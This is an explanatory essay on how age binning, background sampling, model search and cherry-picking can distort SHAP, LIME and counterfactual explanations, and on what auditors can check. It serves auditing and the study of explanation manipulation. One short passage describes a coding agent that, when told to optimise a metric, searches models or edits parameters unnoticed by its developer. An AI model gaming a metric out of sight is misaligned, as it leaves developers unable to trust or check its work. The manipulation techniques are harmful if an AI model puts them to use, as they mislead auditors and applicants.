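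## 2026: Measuring the coding effect against explainer noise

KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random sampling, so running either one twice on the same applicant usually gives two slightly different explanations. If an attribution moves by 0.002 after an analyst bins ages, the change may come from the binning or from the random sampling. In November 2026, Patel measured the effect of binning against the noise floor, which is how far an explanation moves when the same explainer runs on the same input with a different random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices).

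Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on the Adult dataset and froze it. A wrapper then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before passing it to the forest. Patel compared the exact ages with six codings, which used three, five or ten ranges with either equi-width or quantile bins. Patel generated explanations for the same 120 people under every coding, using KernelSHAP with three seeds and LIME with five. Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so with three equi-width bins, each bin spans about 24 years and the wrapper can change a person's age by up to about 12 years.

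### Binning the input and binning the data

Patel first worked out what KernelSHAP computes when a frozen model sits behind such a wrapper. Write $q$ for the binning, which replaces a row's age and leaves its other features alone. The wrapped model is then $f\circ q$, meaning that it applies $q$ first and $f$ second. For each subset $S$, KernelSHAP splices the explained row $x$ with a background row $r$. The age in the spliced row comes from one or the other, and $q$ changes only that number. It therefore makes no difference whether one splices the rows and then bins the result, or bins both rows and then splices them:

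$$q\bigl(x_S,\;r_{N\setminus S}\bigr)=\bigl(q(x)_S,\;q(r)_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

Applying $f$ to both sides and averaging over the background rows gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\Bigl(q\bigl(x_S,\,r^{(b)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)\Bigr)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(q(x)_S,\;q(r^{(b)})_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

The left side is $v(S)$ for the wrapped model with the original data, and the right side is $v(S)$ for the unchanged model with binned data. The Shapley formula uses the model only through $v$, so every attribution agrees as well:

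$$\phi_i(f\circ q;\;x,R)=\phi_i\bigl(f;\;q(x),q(R)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the background data. Patel confirmed this numerically, down to the rounding error of the computer.

The argument works only if each feature is binned separately. If the lender used different age ranges for men and women, a spliced row could combine a woman's age with a man's sex, and the age could then fall in a range that neither original row had used.

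An attribution can therefore change under a frozen model because the lender has coded age differently or because the model is now scoring somebody of a different age, and KernelSHAP can't separate the two effects. Patel calls this the central limitation of the experiment and argues that no design with a frozen model can remove it.

The identity does allow a different split, between the explained row and the background. For Ann and the lender's cut at age 50, computing this split takes one line of arithmetic per case.

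| What the lender bins | Ann's recorded age | Average age in the background | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 40 | −0.20 |
| only Ann's row | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| only the background | 30 | 42.5 | −0.25 |
| both | 40 | 42.5 | −0.05 |

Most of the change comes from altering Ann's recorded age, which adds 0.20. The new background subtracts 0.05, so it works slightly against a lender who wants age to look unimportant. Because the lender's rule is linear, the size of each part doesn't depend on whether the lender bins Ann's age or the background first, but with a forest it generally would.

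The third row of the table is useful to an auditor who has a binned background file but knows Ann's real age. In that case, the SHAP values still explain her real score of 0.25, not the 0.45 she gets once the lender bins her own row.

### Why LIME is different

The identity fails for LIME because LIME doesn't splice rows. According to its documentation, LIME draws numerical values for the altered copies from a normal distribution, centred by default on the feature's average in the training data. For age, this gives exact values such as 43.7. The wrapper bins these values before passing them to the model, but LIME fits its line against the exact ages.

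Binning the data and binning the model's input lead to very different LIME explanations of the lender's rule. LIME recovers a slope of 0.02 per year from the unchanged rule, whether it explains Ann's real row or a binned one. When the wrapper bins the model's input, the score is flat up to age 50, jumps by 0.20, and is flat again. If LIME draws ages with the average and spread of the four applicants and counts all copies equally, the best line through this step has a slope of about 0.004. LIME's extra weight on copies near Ann, who is far from the step, lowers the slope further.

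LIME also has a binning of its own, which Patel had to switch off. By default the software divides every numerical feature into quartiles. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure:

1. Find the four quartile bins of each feature in the data supplied to LIME, which need not be the data that trained the model.
2. For each altered copy, pick one of the four bins at random for every feature, then draw a value inside it.
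3. Record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the explained row's value, as 1 or 0.
4. Fit the linear model to these ones and zeros, giving less weight to copies that differ from the explained row in more bins.

They proved that, apart from sampling noise, the resulting explanation depends only on which bins the explained row's values fall into. It stays the same when a person's values change within their bins, but it can change completely when a value crosses a bin edge.

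Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, so the bin edges are at 30, 40 and 50. Under the lender's rule, the coefficient of age is the average contribution of age in the applicant's own bin minus the average in the other three. A 21-year-old and a 30-year-old both get 0.02 × (25 − 45) = −0.40, while a 31-year-old gets about −0.13.

So an analyst who runs LIME with its default settings bins age, even if the vendor left the data unchanged. The software also accepts deciles or user-defined bin edges, so whoever sets up the explainer can move Ann into a different bin without changing the model or her row. Garreau and von Luxburg add that default LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes, such as decision trees.

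### What moved and what didn't

Rerunning KernelSHAP on exact ages moved the attribution of age by about 0.0003 for the typical person, and rerunning LIME moved it by about 0.0022. The units differ, because a SHAP value here is part of a probability and a LIME coefficient is a slope, so Patel also expressed each attribution as a share of the combined size of all attributions in the explanation. On that scale, LIME was about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP.

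The next table compares the median effect of each coding with the explainer's noise floor. A ratio of 1 means binning changed the attribution of age about as much as rerunning the explainer did.

| Coding of age | SHAP, ratio to floor | LIME, ratio to floor | People whose predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equi-width bins | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
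| 5 equi-width bins | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10 equi-width bins | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3 quantile bins | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 quantile bins | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10 quantile bins | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

The coding effect exceeded KernelSHAP's noise floor under all six codings, but exceeded LIME's only with three bins. When Patel measured shares instead of raw values, LIME's result for three quantile bins also fell just below the floor.

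The low LIME ratios don't mean that binning had no effect. Patel used the same seed for exact and binned ages, so the two LIME runs drew the same altered copies and much of the noise cancelled out. The floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds, where the noise doesn't cancel. A ratio of 0.06 therefore means that ten equi-width bins changed LIME's attribution far less than rerunning it with a different seed would. Someone who ran LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, couldn't have told the effect from noise.

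The two right-hand columns show that a new coding can change the explanations while barely changing the predictions, so an engineer who checks only the predictions could miss the effect. The predicted class changed for between one and seven of the 120 people. The forest's AUC on unseen data, the chance that it scores a random high earner above a random low earner, was 0.9138 with exact ages and at least 0.9097 with the new codings. Yet between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class and had a large change in the SHAP value of age.

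A change counts as "large" here if it exceeds 95% of the changes that reruns produced, which were very small. With ten quantile bins, the median change in the attribution was 0.0009, or less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three equi-width bins, it was 0.0215, or about two percentage points. An applicant or a court would have little interest in the first change but might care about the second.

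The ratios also depend on how many subsets the analyst samples. With 12 features there are 4,096 subsets, and Patel's runs sampled 1,500 of them. An analyst who queried all 4,096 with the same background would get the same explanation every time, so the noise floor would be zero and any change would exceed it. Covert and Lee's *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes a way to reduce the noise with less computing. Whenever the software samples a subset, it also uses the complement. If it queries the model with only age and income known, for example, it also queries it with everything except those two known. In 250 runs on a census income prediction, this pairing visibly narrowed the spread of the SHAP values. An analyst can use the ratio to the noise floor to judge whether a change is distinguishable from noise at a given number of sampled subsets, but has to judge the size of the change separately.

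Binning hardly changed the order of the features. Patel compared each person's ranking before and after binning by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, and the median was at least 0.979 for every coding and both explainers. Rerunning LIME on exact ages disturbed the order more than binning did, with a median of 0.944 between two reruns, though the caveat about shared seeds applies here too. Age still moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME when it was coded in three equal-width bins.

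The median overlap between the three most important features before and after binning was 1.00, the maximum, so at least half of the people kept the same top three. This is weaker than Patel's conclusion that the top of the ranking never moved.

How reassuring the stable rankings are depends on how people use an explanation. A customer who wants the three main reasons for a refusal would usually have received the same answer. But the German judges in the SCHUFA case also wanted some customers to learn how much each rating counted, and those amounts changed.

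### Why SHAP moved more than LIME

Binning changed the SHAP value of age 3 to 14 times as much as it changed the LIME coefficient, with both changes measured as a share of the whole explanation. Patel offers three compatible reasons for the difference and says the experiment can't show which of them are correct.

One possible explanation is that SHAP's efficiency property requires any change in a person's score relative to the average to appear in some feature's attribution. LIME can put such a change into the intercept of its linear model and leave the coefficients the same. The data fit this explanation fairly well. People whose predicted probability changed more also had larger changes in the SHAP value of age, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was around 0.10.

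LIME's explanations may also have barely changed with ten bins because its straight line averages out the steps. A line through many small, even steps has nearly the same slope as a line through the original curve, whereas the slope collapsed when Ann's lender used two lopsided bins. Patel proposes testing this by narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it is smaller than a bin. If the steps are being averaged out, the coding effect should then appear.

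Patel also suggests that LIME's noise hides an effect as large as SHAP's. This could explain why LIME's changes did not exceed its noise floor. It doesn't explain well why they were smaller than SHAP's in every condition, because random noise added to a real change tends to make the measured change larger.

These results don't show that either explainer is better, because, as Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. SHAP's larger response may even be appropriate, since the model was scoring a person of a different age.

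### How much SHAP varies when nobody changes anything

Patel describes changing the seed but doesn't mention drawing new background rows, so the noise floor for KernelSHAP probably covers only the choice of subsets. An analyst who starts from scratch would change both. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (first released in January 2026), Hwang and colleagues measured the effect of changing both. They use "explanation multiplicity" to mean that one decision has several valid but substantially different explanations.

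The study used one seed for training the model and another for the explainer, where the seed mainly determines which 100 rows are drawn at random as the background. It varied one seed while keeping the other fixed, on four datasets and five kinds of model. With five explainer seeds, each person has five explanations, which make ten pairs to compare.

The most striking results come from FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, with the model held fixed. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting whether borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments, two runs disagreed about the three most important features in 49% of comparisons. They disagreed about the single most important feature in 42.9%. On the other three datasets, the top three differed in 24% to 30% of comparisons. (The team reports these figures as the share of comparisons that exceed a randomised baseline. The baseline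 lies below the smallest difference that two top-three lists can have, so any difference counts.)

In the German Credit data, the model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, savings ranked anywhere from first to fourth for this applicant and the number of existing loans from second to eleventh, and no feature made the top three in more than three runs. The rankings were much more stable for the typical applicant in that dataset, who had three features that each made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

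On three of the four datasets, KernelSHAP could query every subset of features, so its results could differ between runs only because of the background rows. Larger backgrounds made the results more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On a small diabetes dataset, it fell to almost zero with the whole training set as background. German Credit has 16 features, too many for KernelSHAP to query every subset, and 9% to 13% of comparisons still differed with the whole training set for most methods and both neural networks. Conditional Shapley values, which average over realistic rows, also varied between runs on the diabetes data, though somewhat less than marginal ones.

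More consistent explanations weren't always more accurate. Using cluster centres as the background, as Slack and colleagues did in 2020, gave very consistent results. But in many of the configurations tested, random rows gave results closer to those based on the full training data.

The loan example shows how drawing new background rows for each run raises the noise floor. If an auditor computes Ann's SHAP values against all four applicants, every run gives −0.20 for age and the floor is zero. If the auditor draws two of the four at random each time, age gets −0.10, −0.20 or −0.30 with equal probability, and two independent draws typically differ by 0.10. Binning changed Ann's attribution by 0.15, only 1.5 times as much. Patel's background had just 40 rows. If each run had drawn new ones, the floor would probably have been higher, and the ratios of 2.4 and 3.4 for ten bins might not have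 stayed above 1.

The two 2026 studies seem to contradict each other about what is unstable. Patel found that the sizes of attributions changed but their rankings didn't. Hwang and colleagues found that rankings changed, but that the distance between two whole explanations almost never exceeded their baseline. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the studies' different baselines. Patel used a very low noise floor, while Hwang and colleagues used the distance expected if attributions were assigned to features largely at random, which is very hard to exceed. A change of 0.002 can be many times Patel's noise floor and still a tiny fraction of that random distance. It can also reorder features whose attributions are almost tied while leaving clearly separated ones in place.

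### The rank shifts of 2025

Patel's stable rankings also appear to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hwang and colleagues, where age moved by up to 20 places for some people, and often by three to five places when it had ranked first. But Patel's experiments differ from theirs in nearly every respect.

| | 2025 | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ACS Income, Virginia, 2018 | Adult, 1994 |
| Model | XGBoost | random forest |
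| Items in the ranking | one-hot columns, probably up to 46 | 12 whole features |
| Model after binning | retrained for the 20-place shifts, frozen for the attack | frozen |
| Bins | equi-width and quantile, plus optimised ones for the attack | equi-width and quantile |
| Main figures | extreme shifts and averages | medians |

Some of the gap comes from how the shifts were counted. Among 12 features, age can move at most 11 places, so Patel could not have found a shift of 20. Medians also hide the extreme cases highlighted in the 2025 figures. The drops of three to five places are for people whose top-ranked feature was age, so its rank could only stay the same or fall.

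Neither study varied the other differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is conjecture. Retraining probably matters, because when Patel trained a second forest on quantile-binned ages, the attributions of 60 people changed about twice as much as with the frozen forest and five bins. Part of that change may come from retraining itself, since models trained on identical data with different seeds can also give different explanations. But retraining can't explain the whole difference, because the 2025 study used a frozen model, and ordinary equi-width bins rather than optimised ones, for the person whose age fell from first place to fifth.

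The kind of model may also matter. Patel's forest averaged many trees, which may have smoothed out the jumps at particular ages. Averaging similarly made large forests harder to misrepresent in Baniecki and colleagues' attack on partial dependence plots. The 2025 explanations may also have been on a different scale. An attribution of 0.99 for one person's age would be implausibly large as a contribution to a probability, so SHAP was probably explaining XGBoost's log-odds, the unbounded score that XGBoost converts into a probability.

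Some of the 2025 shifts could also be noise. On the same Virginia income data, the 2026 multiplicity study found that changing the explainer's seed made more difference than retraining the model. If the 2025 SHAP runs drew their background rows at random, a few people's feature rankings would have changed even without binning. Repeating the 2025 experiment with age ranked among eight whole features, and running several seeds on the exact ages, would show how much of the effect remains.

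## How edited models, biased data and coding choices differ

When age gets a suspiciously small attribution, the vendor may have changed the model, the data rows used to compute the explanation, or how age is coded in those rows. The table compares these three changes for explainers that only query the model.

| | Edited or wrapped model | Biased explanation data | Coding choice |
|---|---|---|---|
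| What changes | the parameters, or a wrapper around the model | the rows or values that the explainer uses | the form in which age or race appears |
| Access the vendor needs | control of the model; a scaffold also needs a sample of real rows | control of the rows the auditor receives | control of data preparation |
| Real decisions | mostly the same, but up to a quarter differed in the 2020 scaffold tests | the same | the same if only the explainer gets the new coding; otherwise some change |
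| Trace | a second classifier and a switch, or odd parameters | a sample unlike the full data, or false records | a column with few distinct ages, and a step in the preparation code |
| Check most likely to find it | reading the deployed code, or querying realistic rows | recomputing with rows the auditor draws | comparing with the raw data and recomputing |

Output shuffling is an exception to the table's row on decisions, because it is meant to change decisions. The table leaves out poisoned training data, which produces a different model that an explainer may describe correctly.

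### Retrained, explainer-only and deployed recoding

Suppose the lender again sorts ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", and Ann's chart now ranks education above age. Whether the chart misleads her depends on where else the lender uses the ranges.

In retrained recoding, the lender trains a new model on age ranges and uses it for its decisions. A small attribution for age may then be correct, but it describes the new model rather than the lender's previous one. If the lender retrains for the audit but keeps using the old model, the auditor has examined the wrong model, however age is coded.

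In explainer-only recoding, a frozen model still scores applicants using exact ages, while the lender gives age ranges only to the explainer. Ann's chart then explains an input that the deployed model never receives when she applies. The 2025 attack by Hwang and colleagues works this way.

In deployed recoding, the model is also frozen, but the lender bins ages before every real decision too, so Ann's actual score is 0.45. The wrapper that Patel put in front of a random forest would be an example if a company deployed it, and it would change the decisions for a few people in a hundred.

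The difference matters if Ann acts on her chart and studies for another year.

| Where the lender uses the ranges | Ann's real score now | After one more year of education |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 0.25 | 0.30, refused |
| in the explainer only | 0.25 | 0.30, refused |
| in the explainer and in real decisions | 0.45 | 0.50, approved |

Her chart is identical in the last two rows because, with KernelSHAP, binning the model's input and binning the data always give the same attributions. So nobody can tell from the chart alone whether it is accurate.

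An auditor could query the model with Ann's row at several ages under 50, and a change in the score would settle the question. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because a tree model might have no split between those ages, or the lender might have put the wrapper only on the auditor's copy. In that case, recorded decisions may help, although the cut at 50 matches all four of them.

Deploying the ranges makes the chart accurate but doesn't make the lender fair. A 49-year-old with Cat's 12 years of education would drop from 0.58 to 0.40 and be refused the loan instead of approved, while a 50-year-old with the same education would still get it.

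### Is recoding different in kind?

Hwang and colleagues distinguish their operations, which they say "a data analyst could legitimately perform", from biased sampling, which an audit might prohibit as explicit manipulation. This view has considerable merit. Replacing an exact age with a range that includes it keeps the record true, and analysts often have good reasons to merge small categories. An auditor who treated every such step as an attack would accuse almost everyone who prepares data.

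The opposing view is based on how the analyst chose the steps. Sharma and colleagues describe X-hacking, the search for a model with a convenient explanation, as "lying through omission". Each decision could pass peer review, but the analyst picks the combination for its result and doesn't report the others. A formal argument also supports this view when the model is frozen. Recoding the data only for the explainer changes the data and the explanation but not the model, which exactly fits Baniecki and Biecek's definition of data manipulation.

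The appeal to standard practice is weakest when data is recoded only for the explainer. Analysts normally bin ages before training, so a lender that trains on exact ages and bins them only for the explainer can't cite that practice. It could still cite privacy, since it may not want to give exact ages to an outsider, but then it should say that the ages are ranges. The model needs a number, so the prepared file lists Ann's age as 40, which is false unless a note says that 40 stands for a range.

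Drawing a small background sample is as routine as binning, so it is unclear why sampling should be worse. Laberge and colleagues turned sampling into an attack by choosing the weights for their effect on the attribution. The 2025 search chose bin edges for the same reason, over 300 trials. If choosing weights this way is explicit manipulation, choosing bin edges this way probably is too.

But the opposing view is also too broad. The formal definition identifies only what changed, so it covers honest analysts as well as dishonest ones. Some searches are also desirable. Because many models are about equally accurate, a developer can look for one that treats groups more equally without losing accuracy, as *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. A lender does something similar when it tries several age codings and deploys a model that relies less on age. Whether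 younger applicants benefit depends on whether the new model uses other variables as stand-ins for age.

On this evidence, recoding is ordinary work when the lender trains and deploys the model on the recoded data and discloses this, but it is a form of data manipulation when the lender gives the recoded data only to the explainer and conceals this. A lender that retrains under twenty codings and deploys the model with the smallest attribution for age is harder to classify. The chart is accurate for the deployed model, but a reader will wrongly take it as typical of what an analyst would have found.

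*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that there is no single correct explanation to compare with, and that this ambiguity gives a provider enough freedom to choose among explanations even without optimising against a particular explainer. If so, such cases are harder to judge, and critics need to show what was wrong with the way the provider chose.

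### What intent adds

An analyst's intent does not affect the accuracy of an explanation. Suppose two analysts both split ages into two groups at 50. One uses that split because it matches the ranges in the lender's annual report. The other tried every split and kept the one that best hid the effect of age. Both of their charts show Ann an attribution of −0.05 for age. If the deployed model uses exact ages, both charts mislead her equally, and she wastes a year of study in either case.

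How an analyst chooses the coding affects what a reader can conclude from the reported value. An analyst who picked at random among exact ages, a cut at 35 and a cut at 50 would report −0.13 for Ann on average, whereas one who searched for the smallest effect would always report −0.05. A small value is some evidence about the model if the coding was chosen without regard to the result. If the analyst searched for a small value, it may show only that at least one coding produces one.

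An analyst can get into the searcher's position without meaning to. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of arriving at a statistical test:

1. There is only one test to run.
2. The researcher picks one of several tests before seeing the data.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run another if the data had looked different.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

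Gelman and Loken think that many researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data, and feel innocent because they know they didn't run many analyses and report the best one. Similarly, an analyst might see age at the top of an attribution chart, decide that exact ages are too noisy, and try some sensible ranges. If age had come fifth, the analyst would have left it alone. The analyst isn't trying to hide anything, but takes a second look only at charts that make age prominent. The comparison isn't perfect, because Gelman and Loken are concerned with p-values, which depend on what would have happened with other data, while an attribution is a calculation about one model. But in both cases, selection favours the convenient result.

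The reader therefore needs to know whether the result influenced the choice. Whether somebody meant to deceive is a separate question that outsiders can rarely answer. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes companies that test for discrimination in many ways and report only the groups or fairness measures that give the answer they want. Its best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica showed that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates, and Meding and Hagendorff decline to say that either side chose its measure to mislead.

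Intent matters more for assigning blame and predicting what the vendor will do next. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) separates unintended harm caused by explanations from deliberate deception, and points out that someone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it deliberately. A lender that binned ages innocently has little reason to refuse a request for exact ages. If the lender instead searched for bins that would distort the explanation, it has a reason to look for another processing step with the same effect.

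Chou and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody intends to deceive. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to optimise a metric. The agent may search through models or edit parameters to improve it, and a developer who doesn't read the code won't notice.

### Hard and soft manipulation

Chou and colleagues ask how far somebody could steer a model's predictions without making it noticeably less accurate. Their starting point is a reference model, the best one found by an honest search. With $L^*$ as its error on held-out data, another model $f$ counts as equally good if

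$$L(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)L^*$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, often 1%. Hard manipulation edits the parameters of a trained model. Soft manipulation trains many models by ordinary means, varying such things as the type of model, its settings and the feature engineering, and keeps one that gives the desired result.

They prove that hard manipulation can be extremely precise. Many models first turn an applicant $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, such as which leaf of each decision tree the applicant falls into. They then take a weighted sum with weights $\theta$ and convert it into a probability. To move one applicant's sum by $\Delta$ and nobody else's, the manipulator needs a change $d$ to the weights such that

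$$d^T\phi(x)=\Delta,\qquad d^T\phi(x')=0\ \text{ for everyone else}$$

This is possible for every applicant if no applicant's list is a weighted combination of the others' lists, which roughly requires at least as many adjustable weights as applicants. On four datasets, Chou and colleagues found that they could reverse the decision for any person in the validation data, with one exception, while staying within the 1% tolerance. However, this requires an oversized model. The one for COMPAS had 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves, for a dataset of 5,278 defendants.

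For soft manipulation, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and counted the people for whom at least one equally good model reversed the reference model's decision. The last column adds four requirements: one on how well the model ranks people, two on whether its probabilities are realistic, and, where the data include protected groups, one on the gap between groups' rates of favourable decisions.

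| Dataset | Reversible decisions, one accuracy measure | With four more requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The manipulator can use a different model for each person, so these figures don't mean that a single model could reverse half of the German decisions. They are more relevant to a dispute about one applicant than to an audit of all applicants.

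Chou and colleagues then consider what an auditor would have to see. Each row of the next table adds to the one above it.

| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| documentation and outputs | passes | passes |
| the ability to query the model | passes | passes |
| training data and code | exposed | passes |
| a search plan registered in advance | exposed | exposed |

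Disclosing the training data and code exposes hard manipulation, because running the code on the data produces the unedited model. It doesn't expose soft manipulation, because the code does produce the disclosed model and the vendor has only left out the models it rejected. The scheme assumes that vendors will describe their work vaguely but won't tell outright lies, for fear of penalties.

Few auditors have a legal right to the access described in the third row. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, and found that no setting requires registration in advance, though some researchers do it voluntarily. For credit scoring, they conclude that Article 86 of the AI Act and the EU's consumer credit directive guarantee only documentation. Under the GDPR, an authority or a court can sometimes obtain the model and its training data as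 well.

All of this concerns predictions, so applying it to attributions requires an inference. One of their own experiments supports that inference. They estimated how much climate change had raised the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California by using models to predict fires in a pre-industrial climate. The reference model's estimate was 32% of the risk, but estimates from equally accurate models ranged from −11% to 48%. With the stricter requirements, the range was 1% to 32%. Accuracy on present-day fires did little to constrain predictions for a climate nobody had observed. LIME and SHAP also depend on predictions for inputs that rarely occur, so their attributions can probably vary similarly among equally accurate models.

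The inference is limited because Chou and colleagues don't mention age ranges. Their examples of data preparation are dropping missing values and pruning correlated features. Their counts of reversed decisions also can't be converted into attribution sizes.

If the scheme does carry over, choosing among models retrained on different codings is soft manipulation, and only a plan registered in advance would expose it. Recoding the data only for the explainer fits neither category, because it edits no parameters and selects no model, and it should be easier to detect than either. The training code would show that the model takes exact ages as input, and querying the model at several ages within one range might show this even without the code.

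### Searching for a convenient explanation

The X-hacking experiments provide more direct evidence about attributions. Sharma and colleagues trained a standard random forest on each of 23 datasets and recorded the model's most important feature according to SHAP. They then ran an automatic model-building program for an hour, looking for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer in the top three.

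For about a third of the datasets, the program found no such model. For a similar share, nearly every more accurate model ranked the feature lower. In that second group, the random forest was the unusual model and an analyst who reported the lower ranking would be giving the typical result, so it is hard to say who would be hacking.

A search aimed at the explanation itself was quicker, finding a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets and within six minutes for 14 of those. On heart disease data, an analyst could also choose among more accurate models in which greater height appeared to raise the risk, lower it or make no difference.

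Whether a search can succeed depends on how much the features overlap. A model can switch its reliance between two features that carry much the same information without losing accuracy, but it is more likely to lose accuracy if it drops a feature whose information no other feature carries. In longer searches covering 92 features, Sharma and colleagues found no suitable model for 20 of them.

Suppose a lender merges all ages under 50 into one category and retrains its model, and the new model gives age a small attribution but is as accurate as before. An auditor can infer that either exact age never improved predictions much or other features now supply similar information. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

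Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study the same problem for counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change would have altered the decision. Ann would have got her loan if she had had enough extra education, if she had been enough older, or if she had been five years older with three more years of education. Suppose the lender promises to report the explanation with the fewest changes. The first two each change only one thing, so the lender can report education, leave out age and still keep its promise.

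Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to such a promise. For each person, the candidates are all the explanations the provider could get by applying any method it considers to any model it considers. The provider ranks them by a fixed rule, including a rule for ties, and a reported explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a provider that reports the wrong candidate by mistake has also cherry-picked. But it assumes that the provider fixed a sound rule without regard to the outcome. A dishonest provider can look at the candidates first and then announce whichever respectable rule ranks its preferred explanation first. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment omittance.

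One test of detection used the Adult dataset and a provider that avoided any explanation mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to report the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the procedure could see that some of the reported counterfactuals were not the closest. When it claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes, there were no discrepancies among the first ten people and eight among the first hundred.

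An auditor who doesn't know the random seeds has a harder task. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average, so it would have looked better by the usual measure. They conclude that reproducing a declared run shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. It doesn't show what else the provider tried. Soft manipulation can therefore go undetected even when the provider discloses the code and data.

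### What an auditor can check

An auditor needs the raw data and the full pipeline, including the exact ages, the original race codes and all the code that leads from them to a decision. A hash of the deployed model, a short string that changes if any part of the model changes, also helps. Patel computed one from every split and leaf value in the forest, and recomputing it after the explanations confirmed that the model had not changed. With this material, an auditor could find explainer-only recoding, hand-picked background rows, and most scaffolds and edited parameters.

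The check would miss a choice among retrained models, because a finished pipeline may contain no record of the discarded ones. It would also miss raw data that the vendor had falsified. A matching fingerprint shows only that the parameters are the same, not that the model receives the same inputs in use.

A plan should specify in advance the bin edges, the merged categories, the background rows, the seeds and the number that represents each range, which is easy to forget. When Patel replaced the midpoint of each of five equal-width bins with the median age, the typical effect of binning on SHAP grew by about a third, and the effect on LIME shrank by about four fifths.

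Chou and colleagues point to drug trials, where researchers register their analysis before collecting data. But a lender already has both the data and the model, so it could try different codings in private and register the one it prefers, much as the company in Laberge and colleagues' scenario ran the auditor's tests before the audit. It is therefore safer for the auditor to choose the coding, or for the whole sector to have a standard, as Hinns and colleagues recommend. The plan must also include a rule for choosing among the results, because a plan that permits 2,000 models without such a rule hardly restricts the vendor.

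A fixed plan may be impractical for models that change constantly. Chou and colleagues suggest keeping a dated copy of each version, so that a court can examine the one that produced the disputed decision.

A fixed plan can also miss what nobody expected. A commenter on Gelman's blog post *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018) describes tumour data that varied with the weekday of the biopsy, because Friday's samples had spent the weekend in a freezer. No plan would have included the weekday. Similarly, a range agreed in advance could hide a sharp drop in scores at one age.

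**An auditor can recompute the result under several reasonable codings.** In that post, Gelman prefers showing all the relevant comparisons to registering a single one. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applies this idea to fairness as multiverse analysis, which makes each hidden decision explicit and shows how it affects the result. The same model got very different fairness scores when only the evaluation choices changed. To check attributions, the auditor would recompute them with exact ages and with several sets of age ranges, then see where the vendor's figure falls. Sharma and colleagues propose a similar comparison across models. An extreme value is consistent with hacking, they note, but it isn't proof.

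To measure the noise floor, the auditor should keep the coding fixed and vary the seeds, and should also draw new background rows if the vendor's runs did so. Hwang and colleagues argued in 2026 that different backgrounds define different target values. A change caused by the background is therefore not just sampling error, and the auditor should report it separately.

The computing can take a long time. In the 2026 study, generating explanations for 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so six codings with five seeds each would take about a month. Patel's explanations took about 2.5 seconds each, so the same thirty runs for 120 people would take about two and a half hours, but a sample that small could miss a minority for whom age matters a great deal.

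If the deployed model receives exact ages, the explanation with exact ages is the relevant one, even if five sets of ranges give a different result. The other explanations show how much the vendor could change the result by choosing a different coding. Agreement among all the codings doesn't rule out manipulation, since a scaffold or a biased background could distort every explanation in the same way. And if the model relies on stand-ins for age, the attribution for age may be small under every coding while younger applicants still fare worse. An auditor would see this only by comparing the model's decisions for younger and older applicants.
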